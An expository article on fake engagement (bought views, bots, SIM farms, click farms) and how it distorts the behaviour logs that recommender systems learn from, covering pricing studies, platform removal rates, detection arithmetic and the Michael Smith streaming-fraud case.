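# Fake engagement and the corruption of recorded user behaviour

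## What logged behaviour records and how it is faked

Fake engagement is recorded activity on an online platform, such as views, clicks, plays, likes or votes, that someone produces to raise a count or a ranking rather than because anyone wanted the item. Companies whose only business was selling views were already operating by 2012, when YouTube warned video makers about them in *Views and 3rd party services*. Besides making counts misleading, fake engagement can distort recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, songs or products each person sees, because they learn mostly from logs of past behaviour.

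Implicit feedback is behaviour recorded during use, such as views, clicks and watch time, that a system treats as a sign of preference. Explicit feedback is what people give on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that most people seldom rate anything, while implicit feedback accumulates from ordinary use. However, implicit feedback is harder to interpret than explicit feedback.

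### From a bought view to a recommendation

A supplier paid to deliver a thousand views of a new video may not need bots. *A View into YouTube View Fraud* (Kuchhal and Li, 2022) studied a popular pirate streaming site that made visitors watch 30 seconds of a YouTube video before their film would start. The videos' owners paid an ad network, which paid the site. Over nine months, Kuchhal and Li collected about 275,000 videos promoted this way. For two of the three suppliers, the first view counts they recorded clustered around a thousand. They suspect that these videos had almost no views until the scheme supplied them.

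Each of the thousand views begins when a player on somebody's screen starts the video. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has added a view to the public count at the first frame in every format (YouTube, 2026). The older, stricter measure, which requires a click to watch or watching past the first seconds, is now called the "engaged view", and the recommendation system did not change. Counting can also miss real viewers. In August 2025, Jeff Geerling, who makes technology videos, and many of his peers saw their views fall sharply while likes and revenue held steady. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, Geerling (2025) pointed to ad blockers that stopped browsers from reaching two web addresses YouTube needs to count a view.

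The platform then writes a row in its log. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a recommender that YouTube now uses, and its training data give an idea of what such a row contains: the video, its channel, how long the user watched, what share of the video that was, and how long ago, with no field for why the user watched.

The system turns the row into a behavioural label, such as "this user liked this video", which becomes the model's training target. In PLUM, the "ground-truth" videos are the ones that users clicked. The system represents each video as a short string of codes and trains a language model to assign a higher probability to the clicked video's codes, given the user's history and present context. A hand-built reward score determines how often each click appears in training. Such a score could distinguish a long watch from a short one, but not a willing watch from an unwilling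 one of the same length, because both produce the same numbers.

Once trained, the model generates a set of candidate videos for each visitor, and a ranking stage orders them. Ranking also uses logged behaviour. YouTube lists average view duration, average percentage viewed, likes and surveys among its ranking signals.

Filtering determines how many of the thousand views travel the whole route. YouTube discards traffic it judges artificial, sometimes well after counting it, and this later removal is called view-count correction. *Explaining YouTube views*, PPC Land's trade-press history of the metric, finds that filtering is the part YouTube describes least precisely. In the past, a view's location alone did not keep it out of training. The system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016) learned from all YouTube watches, including those of videos embedded on other sites,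 and the pirate site's visitors were watching an embedded video.

### Preference and confidence

The standard way to turn such rows into labels dates from 2008, when Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for television programmes. For each user *u* and programme *i* they start from a number rᵤᵢ, the number of times *u* watched *i*. Fractions count: 0.7 means 70% of one showing, and 2 means two complete viewings. They split this number into a preference *p* and a confidence *c*:

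pᵤᵢ = 1 if rᵤᵢ > 0, and pᵤᵢ = 0 if rᵤᵢ = 0

cᵤᵢ = 1 + α rᵤᵢ

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with repetition, and 40 worked well in their experiments. The model gives every user a list of numbers xᵤ and every programme a list yᵢ, and it predicts preference by multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up. Training looks for the lists that minimise

Σ cᵤᵢ (pᵤᵢ − xᵤ·yᵢ)² + λ (Σ‖xᵤ‖² + Σ‖yᵢ‖²)

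The first sum runs over every pair of user and programme, including the great majority in which the user never watched the programme. These unwatched pairs count as "no preference", but with a confidence of only 1, because the user may never have heard of the programme. The λ term keeps the numbers in the lists small so that the model does not memorise its data.

Under the formula, an account that has never played a video contributes *p* = 0 with weight 1. One complete bought view changes this to *p* = 1 with weight 41. If the account plays only thirty seconds of a five-minute video, *r* is 0.1 and the weight is 5, but *p* is still 1. A single account that plays the video a thousand times reaches a weight of 40,001.

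Hu and colleagues had seen similarly large numbers in honest data, because some video recorders taped the same programme for hours every day. For their television data they used a version that grows more slowly with r, c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε), with ε set to 10⁻⁸. Under this formula, a thousand plays by one account weigh only about 1.4 times as much as one play, but a thousand accounts with one play each still weigh a thousand times as much.

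Hu and colleagues reason that confidence should rise with *r* because a single event may have nothing to do with taste, while a recurring event is more likely to reflect the user's opinion. This holds if each row belongs to one person, if that person's taste drives the behaviour, and if any other influences are accidents that tend not to repeat.

"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" acknowledges that a system that tracks users' behaviour "can only guess their preferences and true motives". Its 300,000 "users" were television set-top boxes, and the paper suggests that the busiest boxes served several people each. Because televisions stay on after viewers fall asleep, it halves the weight of the third programme after a change of channel and cuts the weight of the fifth to almost nothing. These adjustments are sensible for accidental viewing, but they do not help against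 someone who fakes repeated viewing, because the formula treats repetition as evidence of real preference.

Current systems are far more complex, but they still treat an account as a person with tastes. YouTube says its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day and compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers.

### Who or what produces the view

Fake engagement varies with who or what produces it. The simplest source is a script. A view bot is software that generates views or live viewers, and YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* bans "viewbotting" by name. A phone farm is a rack of handsets, each of which appears as a separate user. Fake engagement also comes from ordinary people's computers and phones when malicious software infects them and plays videos in the background. Other views and clicks come from paid workers. A click farm is a business that uses such workers,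 or racks of phones, to produce engagement to order.

Members of an exchange ring watch or subscribe to one another's channels, which creators call "sub4sub", so nobody needs to pay. Fake views can also come from a real person's browser when it loads a video out of sight, for example in a "pop-under", a window that opens behind the one the person is using.

*Inside YouTube's fake views economy*, published by The Outline, found that most sellers of YouTube views described them as "real" and offered few details. "Real" could mean that a person saw the video play, that the person wanted to see it, or that the account belongs to the person it seems to belong to. Each of these can be false while the others are true.

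| Source | Event: did a person see it play? | Motive: did that person want it? | Identity: is the account what it seems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | No | No | No, or there is no account |
| Phone farm | Rarely | No | No, one operator runs many |
| Infected device | No | No | Yes, but its owner is not acting |
| Paid worker | Yes | No, the worker wants the fee | Sometimes |
| Exchange ring | Usually | No, the member wants a favour back | Usually |
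| Browser loading a video unseen | No | No | Yes |
| Forced video on a pirate site | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the motive is false in every row, and the log does not record motives. False events and false identities do leave traces. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a study of a news site, dropped every account with more than 13 events a minute as a probable bot before analysing the clicks. This is a reasonable check on the events, but it does not show why the remaining accounts clicked.

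### Hard cases

YouTube tries to define legitimate engagement by motive. Its policy treats engagement as legitimate when "a human user's primary intent is to authentically interact with the content", and as illegitimate when it comes from coercion or deception, or when its sole purpose is money.

Fans who loop a song to push it up the charts are real people who like the song, so *p* = 1 is correct for them in Hu and colleagues' terms. But the confidence is too high. Two hundred plays give a weight of 8,001, compared with 41 for one play, and most of the extra plays are meant to raise the song's chart position. The definition at the start of this section therefore covers the surplus plays but not the first few. YouTube draws a similar line. *How engagement metrics are counted* gives the same video running on several devices, or in several windows and tabs, as an example of "low-quality playbacks"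 that YouTube may discard.

A platform does not always have a reason to be strict about faked behaviour. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups of users who jointly rate an item above their true preference for it. In that model, a platform that measures its success by total engagement does better when users exaggerate than when they are truthful.

Creators can also pay to advertise their videos, and some ads that viewers cannot skip now add to a video's public view count. Google does not bill these plays as views, because a viewer who cannot skip has shown no intent. For the viewer, this is very close to what the pirate site did. But the platform sold the ad and knows which plays came from it, so it can keep them out of the training data, whereas a covertly bought view is recorded as if the viewer had chosen it. This kind of advertising is therefore not fake engagement, although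 a forced ad play is still useless as a behavioural label.

US law treats promotion in general in a similar way. Under guidance from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, followers a business gains by hiring influencers are not fake, because they are real people who chose to follow. However, the law firm BCLP notes in *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* that the agency declined to extend its rule to metrics that the public cannot see but that bring an algorithmic advantage. Much of the data a recommender learns from is of this kind.

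The newest case is an AI agent that browses for its owner. YouTube wants its metrics to come "from actual humans and not computer programs", which would exclude the agent, even though its owner may want what it is looking for. If the agent opens twelve product pages to compare prices, it leaves twelve clicks for someone who wanted one product. This is not fake engagement unless the owner sent the agent to raise a count, but most of the clicks will be wrong as labels of what the owner wanted.

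It may be impossible to distinguish the two situations by looking at a single action. Dastidar (2026) argues in *Behind the Prompt* that a hidden instruction from the owner could have produced any action an agent takes. Dastidar also trained a click model on data from a social platform for agents, and its AUC, a measure of how well it separates clicked from unclicked items, fell by 8.5% as lower-quality agents entered the training data. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that popularity and platform structure drove agents' behaviour more than stable individual tastes did. Both results come from sites built for agents, so the harm to platforms with mostly human users is still a prediction.

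### Errors by chance and errors by design

Random corruption means errors in labels that occur by chance, independently of which item gains. A slip of the thumb is the usual example.

Adversarial corruption means false labels chosen by someone who wants the learner to produce a particular result. That person introduces the labels through data poisoning, which is adding or altering training data to change what a model learns.

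Sybil accounts are accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people. Each has its own row in the data, so the formula counts one party's preference as the preference of many people.

Some errors are unintended but still favour certain items. When viewers fall asleep with the television on, the programme after a popular one gains more false viewing than others. Agents that drift towards popular posts have a similar effect.

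*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) represents an attack by fake users as a single table of zeros and ones, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The fake users' rows sit below the real ones in the same format. A platform could delete the fake rows if it knew which they were, but it seldom knows. One alternative is to give each account a trust weight, a number that sets how much its behaviour counts. The platform can derive these weights from a trusted seed, which is an account or set of ratings known to be honest.

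The contamination fraction, the share of the data that is false, also depends on whether it is measured over the whole log or for one item. A thousand bought views are a negligible fraction of a log with billions of rows, but they are 95% of the recorded views for a new video with fifty genuine ones.

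## What fake engagement costs, who supplies it and how much survives

A thousand fake YouTube views cost an average of $6.70 in August 2026, according to a survey by Surfshark, a privacy software company. Tubefilter's *So, theoretically, how much does it cost to buy fake views* (2026) reports that views were the cheapest product in the survey, and on TikTok a thousand cost $1.40. Likes mostly cost $10 to $25 per thousand, YouTube subscribers cost $78, and comments ranged from $93 on YouTube to $287 on Facebook.

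Part of the reason is probably that a like, subscription or comment requires an account, while a view doesn't. Accounts cost money, and much of the supply chain exists to produce them.

### From a SIM card to an order

Registering an account usually requires a phone number, because most platforms text a code to confirm that a human is there. SIM farms, devices that hold dozens or hundreds of SIM cards, defeat this check. One operator can receive the codes for all the cards and sell each code separately. Account sellers use the codes to register accounts in bulk, and whoever then runs the accounts uses them to produce likes, follows and comments.

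The customer seldom sees any of this. Most orders go through a panel, a website with a price list where the customer picks a platform, a type of engagement and a quantity. A panel does not need its own accounts. *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace* (2015) found traders who bought services from other sellers and resold them at higher prices. NATO StratCom COE's *Black market social media manipulation*, an early study of the suppliers, remarked on how openly the trade operates.

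In October 2025, police seized 1,200 SIM devices with 40,000 active cards from a service that had supplied phone numbers to people in more than 80 countries, CyberScoop reported. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links the network to over 49 million accounts, or more than 1,200 for every card seized. The investigators were pursuing online fraud, with more than 3,000 victims according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). The 49 million figure indicates how many accounts a service at the top of the supply chain can produce, but not how many were used to sell likes or views.

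### The price of a phone verification

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues published a year of prices for this first stage, drawn from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which they built. They identified 17 vendors of phone verifications, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The price index included only vendors whose prices and stock were freely available and whose verifications were of similar quality. Five vendors qualified, according to the index's *Methodology*, although the launch announcement gives the number in use at any one time as four. Every day a script collects the price and stock for each combination of platform and country, across 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions. The averages weight each price by the number of verifications on offer.

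*Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from the University of Cambridge, lists what it cost to verify a fake account between July 2024 and July 2025. A verification cost about 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram and 11 for TikTok. Telegram cost 89 cents and WhatsApp $1.02. Prices varied more between countries, from $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia to 26 cents in the United States, 10 in Britain and 8 in Russia. The team attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But strict rules protect a country only where the number's origin matters. On Facebook or X, an account registered with a cheap Russian number can post about any country's affairs, and most users will not notice.

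This difference also appears before elections. The team examined prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a Telegram verification rose by 12% on average and that of a WhatsApp verification by 15%, while prices for the other six platforms showed no link to the elections. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so a campaign aimed at one country's voters needs numbers from that country. Extra demand from influence campaigns would explain the rises, but the index doesn't record who the buyers are, and stricter checks by the two apps before a vote could also push prices up.

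A working account can cost more than its listed price because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If the first provider charges for failures, a successful verification listed at 10 cents costs about 48 cents on average. Samuel Woolley, an academic who reviewed the paper, told The Jerusalem Post that its method was sound. One vendor objected to the term "gray market" and said that software testers, marketers and people worried about their privacy use its service. Some surely do, but the index cannot separate them from other buyers. It also misses governments that use their own SIM cards and never buy on the open market.

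### What a few hundred euros bought

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga, has bought fake engagement in six rounds since 2019 to see what platforms do about it. Its work is not fully independent of the Cambridge index, because Trementum, the company that ran the latest experiment, also helped develop the index.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and used them to publish 126 posts on non-political subjects. It then ordered engagement from ten providers, which delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The team identified 30,011 accounts behind this engagement. These accounts also promoted cryptocurrency scams, Indian politicians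 and videos of Chinese missiles, so providers use one account for many customers.

The cost of the order is unclear. The main text gives a total of €252, but the executive summary gives that figure for a separate test with adverts, and the costs of that test (€130 for the adverts and €121 for fake comments on them) add up to about that amount. The ten cryptocurrency payments to the providers came to about $230, or roughly €200. The order was evidently cheap, but these totals don't give a reliable price per event.

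The team's market prices are more useful. Ten euros could buy 156,000 views on X, about 6 cents per thousand. Surfshark's YouTube price is about ninety times higher, but the number of middlemen may differ as well as the platform. A ready-made account cost 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 6.7 on YouTube and 71.5 on VKontakte, a Russian network. The Instagram price is far below the average cost of verifying an account there in the Cambridge index, so those accounts probably come from countries where verification is cheapest or have already been used.

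Providers delivered more slowly in 2025, completing about 76.5% of an order within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat slow delivery as a sign that platforms are resisting, though suppliers may also have chosen to slow down.

The team recounted the engagement four weeks after purchase and checked the accounts after five weeks. The table shows the percentage of engagement still online in each round, and the last column shows the percentage of accounts each platform had removed in 2025.

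| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 79.4 | 39 |
| X | 74.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 61.9 | 43.4 | 82 |
| Instagram | 91.8 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 84.0 | 22 |
| TikTok | 99.7 | 84.8 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 68.1 or 83.1 | 4 |
| VKontakte | – | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 70.4 | 96 |
| YouTube | 97.2 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 56.2 | 55 |
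| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100.0 | 55 |

Most of the fake engagement on TikTok stayed up in 2025, but the study gives the share as 68.13% in its table and 83.13% in its text. One of these must be a typing error. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as one of the weaker performers, which fits only the higher figure, but the study doesn't confirm which figure is correct.

Until 2024, only X and YouTube removed much of the fake engagement. In 2025, all six platforms with earlier data improved, and the average share of accounts removed rose from 13% a year earlier to 50.4%. That average gives each platform equal weight, so the share of all 30,011 accounts removed may differ. The improvement is probably real, since it appears on all six platforms. Its size is less certain because each platform had only about 18 posts. The team had also enlarged its pool of providers, so some of the change may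 come from buying from worse sellers.

Deleting an account does not always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts, but their engagement stayed active. Bluesky deleted more than half, and all the engagement remained.

The team reported a sample of the remaining fake accounts, but no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. TikTok, the only company that agreed to discuss the findings, removed the fake engagement from the posts the team had shown it but not from the others.

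### What the payments show about the size of the market

The team paid its ten providers in cryptocurrency on a single day, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced the payments on the public blockchain. Six went to payment processors, which mix their customers' funds, so outsiders cannot trace the money further. The other four went to addresses that the unit could tie to one provider each. Between April 2023 and October 2025, these addresses received $265,261, $123,714, $36,152 and $7,808, about $433,000 in total.

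Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the market is "large and ongoing". The payments support "ongoing", because all four addresses were still receiving money in October 2025. They are much weaker evidence for "large", because average receipts at the four addresses add up to less than $17,000 a month.

The true receipts of these four providers may be much higher, since a provider can create new addresses in seconds and can accept other currencies. They could also be lower, because the unit's tracing software had no name for two of the addresses, including the one with the largest sum, and the unit inferred their owners from the pattern of payments. Even with complete accounts from every provider, adding up the receipts would overstate the size of the market, because when one panel buys from another, the customer's money appears in both sets of receipts.

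The largest recipient, which the study labels as Russian, received much more in 2024, a year with many elections, than it did afterwards. Political customers could be the reason, but the blockchain does not show who paid or what they paid for.

### Other people's television boxes

Suppliers can avoid buying SIM cards, and even equipment, by using other people's devices. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a backdoor on more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes. Google states with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, put it there deliberately to make money. Videostrong sold access to criminal groups and loaded their software onto the boxes. Google and its partners shut the network down in late October 2026. They also took down those groups' servers, which Google expects to cut off at least 10 million more devices.

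Some of the software reported adverts as seen when none had appeared. Another program opened hidden browser windows that scrolled, clicked, typed and played media, according to *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026). Other groups routed strangers' internet traffic through the TV boxes so that it seemed to come from an ordinary home.

The documented uses are advertising fraud and rerouted traffic, not bought views on social media, but a fake view also requires only a hidden window that plays media. This kind of supply is cheap because the owner of the box has paid for the hardware and keeps paying for the electricity and internet connection. The scale is not exceptional. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports over 10 million infected devices in an earlier network. Those devices had no Google certification,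 whereas Videostrong's boxes passed the certification tests because the malicious code arrived only after a box first started.

### Laws against selling and buying

In 2019 the FTC settled its first case against a seller of fake influence, Devumi. The agency alleged that Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and more than 32,000 for fake YouTube views. The settlement barred the company, which had already closed, and its owner from selling fake influence. It also set a judgment of $2.5 million, the amount Devumi had allegedly paid the owner, but suspended all except $250,000. The $2.5 million is nearly six times what the four cryptocurrency addresses received, which is another reason not to take them as a measure of the market.

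The FTC's 2024 rule goes further because it covers buyers as well as sellers. It bans trade in fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots, if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the indicators were fake and the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation. That is about 7,500 times the price of a thousand YouTube views, so the expected fine exceeds the price if a buyer's chance of paying it is above 1 in 7,500. Buyers probably don't think their risk is that high. The StratCom team found its ten providers a year after the rule took effect, and many of them appeared to operate outside the United States.

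Britain has chosen to ban SIM farms. The ban covers devices that can manage five or more SIM cards, according to The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again*, and the government intended it to start six months after the law passed. The Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business* sets out two offences, possessing a SIM farm and supplying one, with exceptions for people who have a good reason or have made proper checks. The maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine.

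The law received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page for the *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*. Reports of the Cambridge study, including the university's own, wrongly date it to April 2025. Six months after assent would be the end of October 2026, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers set the starting dates for most of its provisions. Enforcement does not depend on the ban alone. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a mobile operator's data had helped the National Crime Agency find and disrupt criminal SIM farms in a trial.

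British verifications cost about 10 cents in the Cambridge study, among the cheapest anywhere, so a lasting rise in their price would be an early sign that the ban works. Russia's ban on registering accounts for third parties is a partial precedent. After that ban, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. If Britain's ban has the same result, British numbers will become scarce, but fake accounts on Facebook or X will cost about as much as before.

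### When buying pays

A buyer who wants engagement that lasts has to pay for the part that the platform removes as well:

cost per surviving event = price per event ÷ share that survives

At Surfshark's price and the survival rate in the StratCom experiment, a thousand lasting YouTube views cost $6.70 ÷ 0.562, or $11.92. A thousand on TikTok cost $1.68 or $2.05, depending on which of the two survival figures is right, and a thousand on X cost about 15 euro cents. These numbers are rough because the survival rates cover all types of engagement, not just views.

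The formula also shows that moderate enforcement achieves little. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of fake engagement that survived on YouTube fell from 97% to 56%, which raises the buyer's cost per surviving event by only 73%. Compared with no removal, removing 90% would multiply the cost by ten, and removing 99% would multiply it by a hundred.

Whether the purchase pays depends on what it brings in. If each surviving fake view leads to *g* extra genuine views, and a genuine view is worth *w* to the buyer, then buying pays when

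*g* × *w* > cost per surviving view

The price of advertising, the obvious alternative to buying fake views, gives a rough value for *w*. The StratCom team's adverts brought 206,234 views for €130, or 63 euro cents per thousand. To match that price, a surviving fake view on YouTube has to attract about 16 genuine ones, while on X one genuine view for every four fake ones is enough. The YouTube threshold is probably too high, because the advert price is an average over five platforms and a view from someone who chooses to watch a recommended video is usually worth more than an advert view. Still, the gap between the two platforms is so wide that whether buying views pays depends on the platform.

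Some buyers do not need *g*. An influencer who charges sponsors by follower count profits from the number itself, and so does a musician who collects royalties on fake plays.

Providers deliver most of an order within three days, while survival rates are measured after four weeks. If fake views bring a video extra exposure in its first week, removing them in the third week does not undo that exposure. The buyer's real cost is then closer to the list price than to the price per surviving view.

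The largest cost may be the risk of punishment. Suppose a channel is worth $10,000 to its owner and buying views carries a one in a thousand chance of losing it. The expected loss is $10, which is more than the price of a thousand YouTube views. The expected loss is close to zero for someone with a new channel and nothing to lose.

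## How much of the recorded activity is fake

Nobody knows what share of recorded activity is fake. Fake engagement is probably common, because it is cheap and buying it is often profitable. Platforms can count only the fakes they detect, and the rest look like genuine activity in their logs. Outsiders know even less, because they see only the figures that platforms choose to publish.

Four kinds of evidence are available, and they measure different things.

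| Evidence | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Removal counts | How many accounts or events a platform took down | What share of the total these were |
| Detected shares | The events a platform flagged as fake, divided by all events | How many fakes it missed, and how many genuine events it flagged |
| Outside audits | What happens to fakes that researchers bought or found themselves | How common such fakes are |
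| Court records | What one operator did, often in that person's own emails | What operators who were never caught did |

### One service, two very different shares

Deezer, a French music streaming service, detected fraud in 8% of all its streams in 2025, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). For tracks made entirely by AI, the share was up to 85%. Deezer (2026) said in an earlier release that this share varied "depending on the month", so 85% is a peak, not the yearly average.

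AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. Even if they made up 3%, and 85% of those streams were fraudulent all year, they would contribute 2.55 percentage points of the 8%. At least two thirds of the fraud Deezer detected was therefore on other music. Deezer detected fraud in between about 5.6% and 8% of streams of that other music, a rate far below 85% but across many more streams.

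AI tracks account for less than half of the fraud detected on Deezer, though they are a good place to start looking for it. Their share of uploads is also a poor guide to the amount of fraud. They made up more than half of new uploads at their peak in June 2026, but very few people play them.

Deezer's own policy probably pushes the 85% up, because the share of fake streams depends on the amount of genuine listening as well as the number of fakes. The company keeps AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, so these tracks attract few genuine listeners. At the peak, every 100 streams of AI tracks included 85 fake ones and 15 that Deezer accepted. If recommendations tripled genuine listening to 45 streams, the same 85 fakes would be 65% of the total.

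Deezer also reports 99.8% accuracy for its AI-music detector, which it licenses to other companies. That detector identifies AI-generated songs rather than automated plays, so we can't use its accuracy to judge how reliable the 8% is.

### From the detected share to the true share

Two error rates connect the share that a platform detects to the share that is really fake. Let *f* be the true share of fake events, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *e* the share of genuine events that it wrongly flags. The detected share *d* is then

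d = f × s + (1 − f) × e

and solving for the true share gives

f = (d − e) ÷ (s − e)

If a detector catches every fake and never flags a genuine event, *f* equals *d*. Otherwise the two can differ widely. The table applies the formula to Deezer's 8%, using invented error rates because Deezer gives none for fake streams. The last column shows how much of the log is still fake after the platform deletes everything it flagged, assuming no false alarms.

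| Share of fakes caught | True share with no false alarms | True share if 2% of genuine streams are flagged | Fakes left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.9% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| 25% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

The last column matters most to anyone who trains a model on the cleaned log. If a platform removes the 8% of events it detects as fake, and those are only half of all the fakes, about one in twelve of the remaining events is still fake. Deezer says that fraudulent streams don't affect honest artists' earnings because it removes them from the royalty pool, but this can be true only of the streams it detects.

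Outside audits can estimate *s*, because researchers who buy fake engagement know which events are fake. In the StratCom experiment, roughly 44% of the engagement bought on YouTube had disappeared after four weeks. If Deezer caught fakes at that rate and raised no false alarms, its true share of fake activity would be about 18%. But StratCom did not test Deezer, and music fraud may be easier or harder to catch than bought likes. The experiment also covered only suppliers who sell openly, and people who run bots for their own benefit may take more care to avoid detection.

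The false-alarm rate is harder to check from outside. Platforms rarely want to explain how they recognise fakes, because the explanation would help fraudsters. Even an honest musician whose streams they flag may therefore get no evidence to contest.

### Why 86 million removed accounts is not a rate

TikTok took action on 86 million fake accounts worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*. This figure doesn't measure the share of accounts or activity that was fake at a given time.

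To get from removals to the number of fake accounts present, one has to know how long they last. If new fake accounts arrive about as fast as the platform removes them, then

fake accounts present = removals per day × average lifetime in days

TikTok's figure works out to about 956,000 accounts removed a day. The number present at any moment depends on how long they lasted before removal. It would be slightly under a million if they lasted one day on average, and about 350 million if they lasted a year. Neither number includes accounts that TikTok never catches.

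A rise in removals is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that more fakes arrived or that TikTok got better at finding them. TikTok can also remove a large number of accounts and still miss many of the ones that sellers use. StratCom bought fake engagement on TikTok and found that, after five weeks, the platform had removed only 4% of the accounts that supplied it. This may be because TikTok catches most fake accounts soon after registration, before they have done anything, and the ones that survive long enough to be sold are harder to find.

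Even a perfect count of fake accounts would not give the share of fake activity, because a few accounts can produce a great deal of it. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man* reported that prosecutors showed the man's 244 tracks had been "listened to" 5.5 million times in one week. Hypebot's *In 1 week this bot farm generated 5.5m fake streams* (2024) reported that just 20 accounts produced most of those streams. That is at least 2.75 million streams, or an average of at least one play per account every 4.4 seconds, day and night. Those accounts would add only 20 to a count of removed accounts that runs into the millions.

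### The Michael Smith case

Court records can describe fake activity that platforms accepted as real at the time. The most detailed example is the case of Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina who collected royalties on streams by his own bots from 2017 to 2024. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, quotes emails in which Smith calculated the size of the operation.

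In October 2017, Smith counted 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts on the streaming platforms, for a total of 1,040 bots. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, for a combined 661,440 streams a day. At an estimated half a cent per stream, this came to $1,207,128 a year.

Smith made this estimate a year before he began streaming AI-generated songs, but later reports, such as Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*, often attach its numbers to the scheme's peak. The operation became much larger. At times he had as many as 10,000 active bot accounts. In February 2024 he boasted that his music had produced over 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, an average of more than 2 million streams a day.

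Smith needed the AI songs because a huge number of streams on a few songs would have stood out. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied him with tracks, eventually hundreds of thousands of them, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names. Prosecutors understated the streams per song when they wrote that a billion streams spread over tens of thousands of songs would mean only "a couple of times" for each, since 50,000 songs would get 20,000 streams each. Still, if Smith had 200,000 songs, 4 billion streams over about five years would be only roughly 11 a day for each one.

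For any of these songs, the contamination fraction must have been close to 100%, since hardly anyone else had a reason to play them. Across all streams on the same platforms it was much smaller, but the indictment does not give the platforms' totals. Smith's lawyers relied on this contrast when they called the losses "a drop in an ocean", according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Platforms pay royalties from a shared pool, in proportion to streams. If 1% of the streams they count are undetected fakes, everyone else together loses 1% of the pool, which is little for each artist but can total millions of dollars.

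Smith's bots played his songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music in April 2023, about nine times the streams of Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026). The comparison may cover only family plans, which would leave out Swift's listeners on other plans. Novaknown describes both numbers as streams from family plans only, and Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* also links Smith's number to family accounts. Smith usually bought family plans because they cost less per user.

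The figure of 80.9 million streams is plausible. It works out to 2.7 million streams a day, about four times the 2017 estimate. At 636 streams per account a day, Smith would have needed around 4,200 accounts, fewer than half of the 10,000 that prosecutors described.

### What the platforms and royalty agencies had noticed

Smith's streams drew some suspicion. In March 2018, a distributor that delivered Smith's music to the platforms told Smith that one song showed signs of streaming abuse. In October, after reports from several platforms, the distributor announced that it would remove all of Smith's releases. A streaming platform accused Smith of fraud in 2019. In 2023, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some of the royalties that US songwriters earn from streaming, stopped paying Smith.

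Smith denied everything and demanded proof, as an innocent musician would have, and the scheme continued. Flagging one song or withholding one kind of royalty does not identify all the accounts involved, so a platform can catch an operator and still count most of that operator's streams as genuine.

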